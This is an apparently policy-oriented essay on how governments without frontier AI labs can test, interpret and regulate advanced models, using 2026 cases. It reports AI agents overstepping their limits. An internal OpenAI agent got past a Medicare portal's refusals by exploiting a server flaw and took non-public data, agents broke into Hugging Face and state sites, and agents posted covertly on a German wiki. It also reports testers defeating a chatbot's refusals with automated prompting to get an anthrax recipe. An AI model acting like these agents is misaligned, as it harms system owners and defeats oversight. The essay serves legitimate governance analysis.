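# Can governments without frontier AI labs assess and regulate advanced AI?

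## What must a government be able to do to judge an advanced AI model?

Advanced AI models learn from large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models, which people use almost everywhere. Most governments therefore have to make decisions about products whose makers are outside their jurisdiction and whose workings few of their officials have examined.

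A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its products are general-purpose AI models, which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that other companies can build into their own products. Many general-purpose models are far less capable than frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as the most capable subset of general-purpose models, because generality refers to the range of tasks a model can perform, not how well it compares with its contemporaries.

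An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can prevent it from doing. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails to break into a practice server on one attempt may succeed with better tools and a hundred attempts, so a low score can reflect either a weak model or inadequate testing. Developers publish their own test results and their judgement of a model's safety in a system card. Some also give outside testers access to a model before its release, known as pre-deployment access. Those testers may come from an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to test them. Official names vary, and Britain's is called the AI Security Institute.

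### Five tasks and one decision

Suppose a foreign developer announces a model that can find flaws in software, and states in the system card that the model is safe to release. Banks want to use it to search their own code, and a finance ministry must decide whether to let them.

A similar case arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company says outperforms people at certain cybersecurity tasks, as Singh reported in *Why Indian govt is warning banks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. Unlike the imaginary developer, Anthropic decided against a public release, citing security risks, and let a limited set of organisations use the model for defence. Finance ministries and bank supervisors in other countries still had to respond.

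To judge an advanced AI model for itself, a government has to get access to the model or information about it, test it, interpret the results, decide what to do, and enforce that decision.

Anyone can read a published system card, and a ministry can buy an account once a model is on sale, but testing a model before release or with its safeguards switched off requires the developer's consent. By June 2026 Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to more than fifteen countries, including India. Yet *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps, draw action plan* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) cites a senior executive at an Indian financial technology company who said that firms in the sector had asked to evaluate the model and its safeguards under controlled conditions and were still waiting for Anthropic's approval. This is one unnamed executive speaking for companies and not for the central bank, so it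 is weak evidence about governments, but it does show that the developer has to give permission. Indian firms could meanwhile try other advanced models already on public sale, which would give them a rough idea of what such tools find in a bank's code but no information about the safeguards on Mythos. A ministry in the same position has only the developer's word about those safeguards.

If the developer grants access, the ministry has two claims to test. To check the model's ability, testers plant flaws in software and count how many the model finds and how many it turns into working attacks. To check its safety, they pose as criminals and try to get past its refusals. One successful attack proves that the model can attack, but if testers fail for a week, a better team might still have succeeded.

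Such testing also requires a sealed environment and people who know how to keep it sealed. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A ministry that ran its first cyber evaluation on an office network might cause the kind of incident it was trying to prevent. If it cannot test at all, it has to rely on the developer's figures and cannot check whether they are accurate.

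Suppose the tests show that the model finds 70 of 100 planted flaws. What that score means for a bank depends on the software the bank uses. Indian banks run on legacy systems that take time and money to upgrade, according to *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos* (Das and Panda, 2026). If all 100 flaws were in modern web software, the score reveals little about the risk to a decades-old payments program. The International Monetary Fund, quoted in the same paper, said advanced models also make it likelier that attackers will find weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time, causing correlated failures. Forty banks with the same software could all be in trouble on the same day, and a test on one bank's code would not reveal that risk. Interpreting the score takes somebody who understands evaluations and somebody who understands bank systems, and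 they have to be able to talk to each other. Without them, the ministry could wrongly take the score as alarming or reassuring.

Test scores alone cannot settle whether to approve a model, because refusal and approval both have drawbacks. Refusal leaves the banks to look for their own flaws with slower tools, and it does not keep the model from attackers. Anthropic itself indicated that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos during testing, as Singh reported. As for approval, the Indian firms were asking whether using advanced models would conflict with rules on keeping data in the country or expose their internal systems. A testing institute can inform this choice but usually has no authority to make it, and if no other body has that authority, every bank decides for itself.

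Suppose the ministry approves the model on condition that banks run it only on isolated copies of their code. The ministry can enforce this fairly easily, because banks hold licences and expect inspections. It is harder to control the developer, which can change the model a month later, loosen a safeguard or withdraw the service. A government with no leverage over the company may learn of this only from the news. If the model has changed, the approval no longer covers the version in use, and the ministry has to start again by getting access to the new one.

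Several regulators acted in 2026 without doing all of this. Canada's bank regulator warned bank technology chiefs about Mythos in an April email, which became public under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The Reserve Bank of India told banks to complete a board-approved assessment of gaps in their defences and to draw up an action plan by the end of June. Its deputy governor said the Reserve Bank would coordinate with the government and other regulators once details of corporate participation emerged (Free Press Journal, *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*). The Australian Securities and Investments Commission wrote to Australian financial firms along similar lines.

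These regulators used their existing relationships with the firms they supervise. Nobody needed to test the model first, because telling a bank to strengthen its defences is good advice whether or not the developer has described its model correctly. The ministry in the imaginary case has the harder task of deciding whether to believe the developer's statement that the model is safe. For that, someone must have had access to the model, tested it and interpreted the results, though that person could work for another government.

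### Which governments

Much of the policy literature calls governments without frontier AI labs AI middle powers. Some writers reserve the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for developers. They instead define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies and public bodies use AI models.

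The study identifies which jurisdictions host a frontier developer using a threshold from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest models. The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion arithmetic steps, in the training of a single model. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026. The study covers twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil, Peru, Switzerland and the European Union as a whole.

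The test is clear, but it measures an input to training rather than a model's capability. The figures are outsiders' estimates, and better training methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as an older one above it. A country can also leave the category with a single training run.

Among countries without a frontier lab, France and Canada come closest to having one. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes them as leading labs with substantial backing from their home governments. Unlike most of their counterparts, French and Canadian officials have people within their own borders who have trained large models and can explain how it is done, but this does not give them access to other developers'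 models. A company below California's threshold can still be subject to other rules on powerful models, since the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, but Google bought the company in 2014 for more than $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss for Britain. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom among their twenty, apparently because their rule treats Google, which has its headquarters in California, as the developer. SB 53 similarly counts companies as affiliates if one controls the other. British authorities are still in a better position than their place on that list implies, because they can regulate the London office, hire people who leave it, and run one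 of the two institutes on which other governments most depend. Britain can therefore test advanced models as the United States can, although, like the middle powers, it doesn't control a frontier lab.

The rest differ in their capacity to test models. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, but only the European Union's AI Office has powers to act on the results. The sample leans towards countries with some influence on AI policy, and the United Nations has 193 members, so the large majority of governments have no such body. They would have to start from scratch or use other people's results.

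### Why using other people's results takes knowledge of one's own

Using other people's results requires investing in knowledge of one's own. The standard argument for this comes from research on business. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, sought to explain why some firms profit from discoveries made elsewhere and others do not. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. On this account, research and development produces new knowledge and also keeps the firm able to understand what others produce.

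Part of the paper's evidence is an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. The paper also cites earlier studies in which companies with their own research made better use of outside information. Its own test is indirect. If firms value absorptive capacity, conditions that make learning more worthwhile should also affect their research spending. The test measures that spending, so it doesn't show how well the firms understood what they read.

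Much of Cohen and Levinthal's argument about firms also applies to ministries. They doubted that a firm could buy the capacity to use outside knowledge by hiring staff or consultants, because part of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and problems. Similarly, a ministry that pays a contractor to test the model still needs someone who knows how the country's payment system works. They also doubted that one well-informed "gatekeeper" was enough, since colleagues need some background to understand what the gatekeeper tells them. A single AI adviser in the minister's office would face the same difficulty.

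They also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer notice that the field has become important. It therefore sees no reason to start again, while catching up becomes more expensive. A government without AI expertise may likewise underestimate its need for that expertise.

According to the theory, a firm's own research adds nothing to its capacity to learn when outsiders can absorb the knowledge without special training. In-house expertise matters more when the knowledge is complex and presented without the reader's needs in mind. A system card fits that description for a bank supervisor. A report that a foreign institute wrote to answer the supervisor's questions would take less expertise to understand, so the expertise a government needs depends partly on who is writing for it.

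Zahra and George (2002), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, divide the concept into potential and realised capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire outside knowledge and make sense of it. Realised capacity is the ability to combine that knowledge with what the organisation already knows and put it to use. For the ministry, access and interpretation build potential capacity, and it realises that capacity when it makes a decision it can enforce. Running tests is the closest thing a government has to a firm's own research.

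There is little evidence that the idea works in government. *Absorptive capacity in the public sector*, a review of work from 2010 to 2026, describes empirical research on the subject as still scarce. In *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, Butler and Ferlie (2019) followed an English police force and an education partnership as they developed and adopted a project-management tool. They found that new knowledge came into use only where experienced project managers could turn obstructive routines into helpful ones, and that this mattered from the start, not just in the later stages. However, the study covered only two agencies, and adopting a project-management tool is very different from judging a frontier model.

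Governments also differ from firms in ways that make judging a technology both harder and easier. A firm that misjudges a technology finds out when its profits suffer, whereas a ministry that misjudges a model may not find out until, say, a bank fails. Cohen and Levinthal were also writing about knowledge that leaks out through universities, suppliers and rivals, while a frontier lab can keep its most important test results to itself. But a government whose officials know what to ask for can order a developer that sells in its market to explain its work, which a firm cannot do to a competitor.

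## Which governments have people who can test these models?

The British and American governments both run institutes that test frontier models before release. Several other governments have set up similar bodies, but a body can exist for some time before it has staff who can test a frontier model.

The table describes eleven jurisdictions as of late 2026. A dash means no source named in this section gives the figure, though the body itself may publish it. The last column refers to Claude Mythos Preview because reporters established which governments outside the United States had the model for safety testing when Anthropic announced it.

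| Jurisdiction | Testing body founded | Technical staff | Budget | Tests of unreleased frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Over 100 (October 2026) | £66 million a year (2026) | Yes, including Mythos in April 2026 |
| United States | By November 2024 | – | About $10 million a year (2026) | Yes (October 2026) |
| European Union (AI Office) | – | – | $51 million, allocated in 2025 | Not Mythos in April 2026 |
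| Canada | – | – | $36.5 million, allocated in 2025 | Not Mythos in April 2026 |
| India | – | – | About $2 million, initial allocation for AI trust and safety | Not Mythos in April 2026 |
| Australia | 2026 | – | – | Not Mythos in April 2026 |
| France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | – | – | – | Not Mythos in April 2026 |

An entry of "not Mythos" doesn't rule out tests of other unreleased models.

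### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best documented of these bodies and, on these figures, the best funded. It reports funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million). It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

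A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes what such a staff can do. Four of the institute's experts spent a day trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. In April the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

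Few governments could easily hire people who can test these models. Apart from senior leaders, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The institute attracts recruits with other benefits, including "priority access to top models". A government without that access would need another way to attract staff, and without the staff it has less to offer a developer in return for access. Britain got both the access and the staff early, after Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI companies in 2023.

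According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government's October 2026 budget package included a further £120 million for the institute. AFP gives no period for that sum, so it can't be added to the yearly figure. More funding also does not secure access to models, which depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The institute lost early access to new models in the autumn of 2026 and regained it after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

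The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The centre had no permanent director. The government had hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

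Even so, the centre has a role in federal testing of frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The same report, relying on the news site The Information, says three of the centre's senior officials are moving to the White House. Losing them could matter a good deal to such a small body. In June, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

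Sources disagree sharply about the American institute's budget. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias reports that the institute was allocated $82 million in 2025, though that sum may cover several years. This would make it the best funded of the four institutes Dias compares, ahead of those in Britain, the European Union and Canada. The Associated Press, the New York Times and an opinion piece in Mint all give about $10 million, which would make it the worst funded. The table uses the press figure because the three reports are more recent and agree with one another, although they may share a source. The European and Canadian figures come from the same list as the $82 million, so they deserve some caution.

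### What the international network gives its members

Every jurisdiction in the table except India belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members agreed on the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and describes Britain's task as helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests.

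The US government has described its own purpose differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from the standards institute that houses the American centre, lists American aims that include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. According to the statement, the centre will also use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests. One of the two strongest testers in the group therefore has aims beyond giving other members neutral technical help.

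Members do benefit from exchanging methods through the network. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing. In 2025 every member except the United States took part in a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. An official with little experience could learn from such an exercise how a more experienced institute designs a test and scores the answers. Several national institutes also use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations, though non-members can download it too.

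Neither government's announcement mentions sharing unreleased models, staff or money. The Mythos case suggests that membership does little to get a government access to a developer's models. Of the nine members other than the United States, only Britain had Mythos to test in April 2026. The other eight, including the European Union, had to wait for what Anthropic and the British institute chose to publish.

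Membership also does not show that a government has a testing institute. Australia was a member by December 2025 but did not open its centre until 2026. India has an institute but is not a member, and neither is China.

Kenya is the network's only developing country. It took part in the 2025 exercise, which included Kiswahili, a language that few testers in London or Washington probably speak. Kenya can therefore contribute language skills that its richer partners need, and its officials can learn from those partners. But neither announcement gives Kenyan officials the right to examine a new model before the country's banks and ministries start to use it.

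### The majority of states

Dias's brief is the closest look at the obstacles facing the many states that have neither an institute nor a place in the network. It draws on documents, a working group at Partnership on AI, and interviews with 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa who work in "AI assurance", a broad term for assessing whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The interviewees that Dias describes came from civil society, assurance firms and universities, so the findings are more about testers outside government than about ministries. They also cover testing of every kind, most of it simpler than a frontier cyber evaluation.

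Many interviewees said a lack of computing power was a major obstacle. According to a study that Dias cites, three quarters of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, are in the United States, and only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI. Testing a medium-sized or large model on one's own machines takes at least four to eight of these processors, and a very large model may take dozens.

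This obstacle may be smaller for a government than it looks. A tester who reaches a closed model over the internet uses the developer's machines, so the main expense is the developer's fee. Dias reports that researchers on HELM, a Stanford project that compared 30 models in 42 scenarios, paid $38,001 for access to the closed models and needed about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Renting processors from Google costs between $500 and $64,000 a month. A university department might be unable to afford the top rate, but a year at that rate costs $768,000, less than a hundredth of the British institute's funding. These sums are a lower limit, because tests in which a model works through a long attack cost more per attempt than HELM's questions and answers, but many finance ministries could still afford such tests.

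A government can rent processors within a day, but training an evaluator takes years. Technical testing requires skills in machine learning, programming and statistics, and judging a model's effects on people also requires social scientists, lawyers and specialists in the field where it is used. Dias found that developing countries have few courses in these subjects, that training costs more than many people can pay, and that those who qualify often leave for better salaries in richer countries. One interviewee said that certification bodies lacked the money and staff to take on AI.

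Local testing also takes time, mainly because most published tests are in English and reflect Western concerns. BBQ, a standard set of questions for detecting social bias, covers race, religion and disability but not caste, which matters a great deal in India. Before Indian evaluators could test a model with an adapted version, they had to check the question templates by hand, have people review them for local relevance, machine-translate them into seven languages, have translators correct the results, and devise new measures.

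A country without a frontier lab can do such work. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, brought together native Hindi speakers, including social workers and journalists, and produced about a thousand prompts for testing how models handle hate speech and sex-related crimes. An institute abroad could hardly have done this. Less than a fifth of the world's population speaks English, and participants in the 2025 joint exercise concluded that safeguards were weaker in other languages. But knowing Hindi or Kiswahili helps much less in testing whether a model can break into a payments system, the finance ministry's question from the previous section.

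The law can make testing more expensive. Because of Kenya's data protection law and the rules of neighbouring countries, AICE Africa, a research organisation based in Kenya, had to keep data on local devices and use blockchain cryptography to assess AI safety. Dias considers both techniques very hard and expensive to set up, and thinks anonymised data could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the price.

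Developing countries differ widely in their ability to deal with these problems. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts them into four types based on their capability and what they want from AI policy. Capability has five parts: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions.

- Most members of the African Union put economic development first.
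- Southeast Asian countries, through their regional association ASEAN, try to balance outside rules with regional ones.
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the means to seek rules and technology of their own.
- Pacific island states and Caribbean nations work mainly within institutions that others have built.

Cai and Guan observe that many small island states depend heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A template can supply the text of an AI law, but the country still needs someone who can tell whether a developer's safety report satisfies it. Such a state could not run a testing institute like Britain's, but even one official trained to assess these reports would improve its position.

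The four types reflect both countries' resources and their goals, so they don't rank countries by their ability to test models. India and Saudi Arabia belong to the same group, although India has an AI safety institute and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has people who can test a model. Dias puts India's initial allocation for trust and safety at about $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million, so even the group with the most resources spends a small fraction of what Britain does.

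### Why readiness indices are weak evidence

Readiness indices rank countries by how well prepared they are to use or govern AI. They typically score national strategies, laws, digital infrastructure and general levels of skill. A country's rank is very weak evidence of whether it could assess a frontier model.

A government can publish an AI strategy without hiring anyone who can evaluate a model. Cai and Guan make a related criticism of studies that compare only policy documents. They argue that such studies cannot explain why some countries shape rules while others copy them, so they add measures of capability. Of the items under their five headings, which range from patents to electricity supply, the number of technical staff in the public sector comes closest to measuring the ability to test models, and a country could score well on everything else without having any such staff.

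The number of data centres in a country also doesn't measure what its government can do. Cai and Guan cite one source that counts about 369 data centres in China and about 500 in Germany, although China has frontier labs and Germany has none. The United States has roughly nine times as many data centres as Britain, but its testing centre has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The counts also vary by source. For the United States, Cai and Guan give 4,438 in one place and more than 5,400 in another.

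Very low scores are more informative, because a government in a country with poor internet connections and few graduates probably has no evaluators. Only 38 percent of Africans had a stable connection in 2024, according to Dias. In a higher-ranked country, a minister would learn more by asking the country's own institute which models it has tested, whether it had access to them before release, and how many of the people who did the testing still work there.

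## What can a government learn from what developers disclose?

A government that runs no tests depends mostly on what developers tell it, some of which is public. Besides system cards, the leading developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous levels of ability and promise particular safeguards once a model reaches them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

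Developers also disclose some information privately. A developer may notify an organisation after one of its models has entered that organisation's computers without permission. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents by October 2026, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A notice normally goes to the organisation affected, so a ministry elsewhere that runs the same software may not hear about the incident.

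Companies also sign memoranda of understanding with governments. A memorandum usually records what each side intends to share and is not legally binding, so a company can withhold something without breaking a rule. The British institute's early access to models also depends on voluntary agreements.

Developers can choose the subject of their private briefings. A freedom-of-information release by DISR (2026), the Australian industry department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, includes emails from December 2025 in which OpenAI sent officials a press release about skills and a blog post before a launch event. Officials may have discussed safety with the company on other occasions, but frequent contact does not prove that they did.

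### What an outsider can check in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

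An outsider can check some of the scores in the system card. HealthBench, for example, is OpenAI's public set of health conversations, so anyone with an account can run Astra on it and compare results. According to the card's dated list of changes, the company corrected Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test (OpenAI, 2026). A ministry that read the card on launch day therefore had wrong figures for 19 days, unless it reran the test. Outsiders can also try to get the public version to help with a cyberattack, though a failed attempt proves little.

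The "Critical" rating is much harder to check. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions first. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary, points out that the version a business can buy off the shelf is deliberately less capable than the one the developer has tested. A ministry with an ordinary account would therefore test a more restricted product than the one OpenAI rated.

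Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word on how Astra behaves at work. The company simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reported that Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison without those tasks and the rules for issuing a warning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote before the launch that it "believes", based on tests run after the break-in, that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented it. The claim may well be true, but only OpenAI has the records needed to test it.

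A card does not cover matters such as how the model would perform against a particular country's payment software. It also describes a model the company is releasing, whereas some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved internal models. When OpenAI published the Astra card, its security team had known for three weeks that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Australian officials learned of the break-in from an email a week after the card was published, not from the card itself.

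### Self-reporting and its defence

A developer that writes its own safety report decides which tests to run, which score counts as dangerous and which results to publish. It also earns money from the model only if the model goes on sale.

Developers can change their risk thresholds from one system card to the next. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator known as thezvi says Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to reach the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to make such a weapon, but now it has to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. A model could therefore pass the old threshold and remain below the new one. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy document but a clarification in the system card. Someone who understood the terms could notice this by comparing two public documents, without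 access to the model, but an official who read only the system card would probably have missed it.

Defenders of self-reporting reply that nobody knows a model as well as the company that trained it, and that companies do publish findings against their own interest. Anthropic's recent cards support them. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release, posed "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is another example, since it came with limits on what the company could sell.

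Developers also bring in outside testers. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic cites tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and says the findings are consistent with its own assessment. This is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, though the card gives readers only Anthropic's summary of what METR found.

The cards are therefore more than advertising. But "low" and "very low" are Anthropic's own categories, and a reader who sees the rating rise can't tell whether it rose far enough. An unfavourable finding in one card is also weak evidence of how much a company leaves out of the others.

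Information that companies leave out of their disclosures sometimes emerges later. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their account in September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company presumably knew its agents best in this case too, but the public learned of the episode because outside researchers investigated it.

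### The Medicare intrusion

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had an ageing website where researchers could look up aggregated statistics. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened to that website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day.

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved non-public statistics, read parts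 of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI itself found out about the Medicare intrusion only in August, when its security staff reviewed billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. They had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, Australian time. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. A meeting about a week earlier between Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, had not produced a formal notice.

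Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September, Australian time.

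No published evidence shows that any Australian agency had noticed the intrusion before the email. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email.

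Once they had the email, Australian officials could check a good deal themselves. They confirmed the flaw and searched the agency's own logs for signs that the agent had done more than OpenAI described. They knew less about other websites. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles describes the agents' contact with three more sites, including one run by the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, as apparently "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. The New South Wales premier had also said that an agent got into a research database at the crime statistics bureau, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

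Outside experts uncovered some of the agents' activity without OpenAI's records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes how Transluce, an independent research lab, studied requests that the agents had sent through a free service for scanning web addresses. Transluce found that agents had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare's site for flaws on 20 and 21 June. After a firewall blocked them, they fetched the file, which was public anyway, from another of the institute's servers. Transluce saw no sign of a successful break-in at the three sites it examined, but it could not rule out attempts that had left no public trace. The Medicare portal was not among the three, so a skilled team working from public evidence missed an episode more serious than the minor one it found.

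Kwon apologised at the hearing. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and that its staff had written to technical staff because they treated the matter as a technical one, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company now monitors models in training in real time and had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia, a claim the committee had no way to verify. Both companies acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether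 to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the incident. The government plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only to "consider" mandatory reporting, though Albanese presented it as settled. Notification remains voluntary for now, and the government does not expect to introduce legislation until 2027. It has not released the full review. HeadTopics reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody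 had formally reported a crime.

### What expertise could have changed

In Australian time, 83 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's email. For the first 54 of them OpenAI did not know about the intrusion either, so a duty to report known incidents would have made no difference during that period. Better monitoring at Services Australia might have detected it sooner. In 2024 the national auditor found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Catching an intruder in a government's own server takes ordinary cybersecurity skills, which a country can build without knowing how frontier models work.

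For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew and Australia did not. More experts in Canberra could not have revealed what OpenAI's security team had written down, but a legal reporting deadline could have shortened the wait considerably. The AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the government received the notice, simply because nobody had told it.

System cards leave similar gaps. An official with the right training can rerun a public test or notice that a threshold has changed, but can't examine the 54,000 Codex tasks unless OpenAI agrees or the law lets a regulator demand documents from a developer, as it does in the European Union.

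A government with a right to the records would also need people who knew what to ask for. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its own data for incidents, using around 7,000 processors and relying on its own models for much of the reading. No ministry could go through that much material, so officials would have to choose which records to request. Information Age reports that the Australian Computer Society raised the same concern about the November plan. The society asked the government to set out what skills the people who test models and investigate incidents must have, and where it would find such people.

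## How far can other governments rely on the American and British institutes?

A government that cannot test a frontier model can still read what another government's testers found. Those findings now come mostly from the British institute, because the American centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed.

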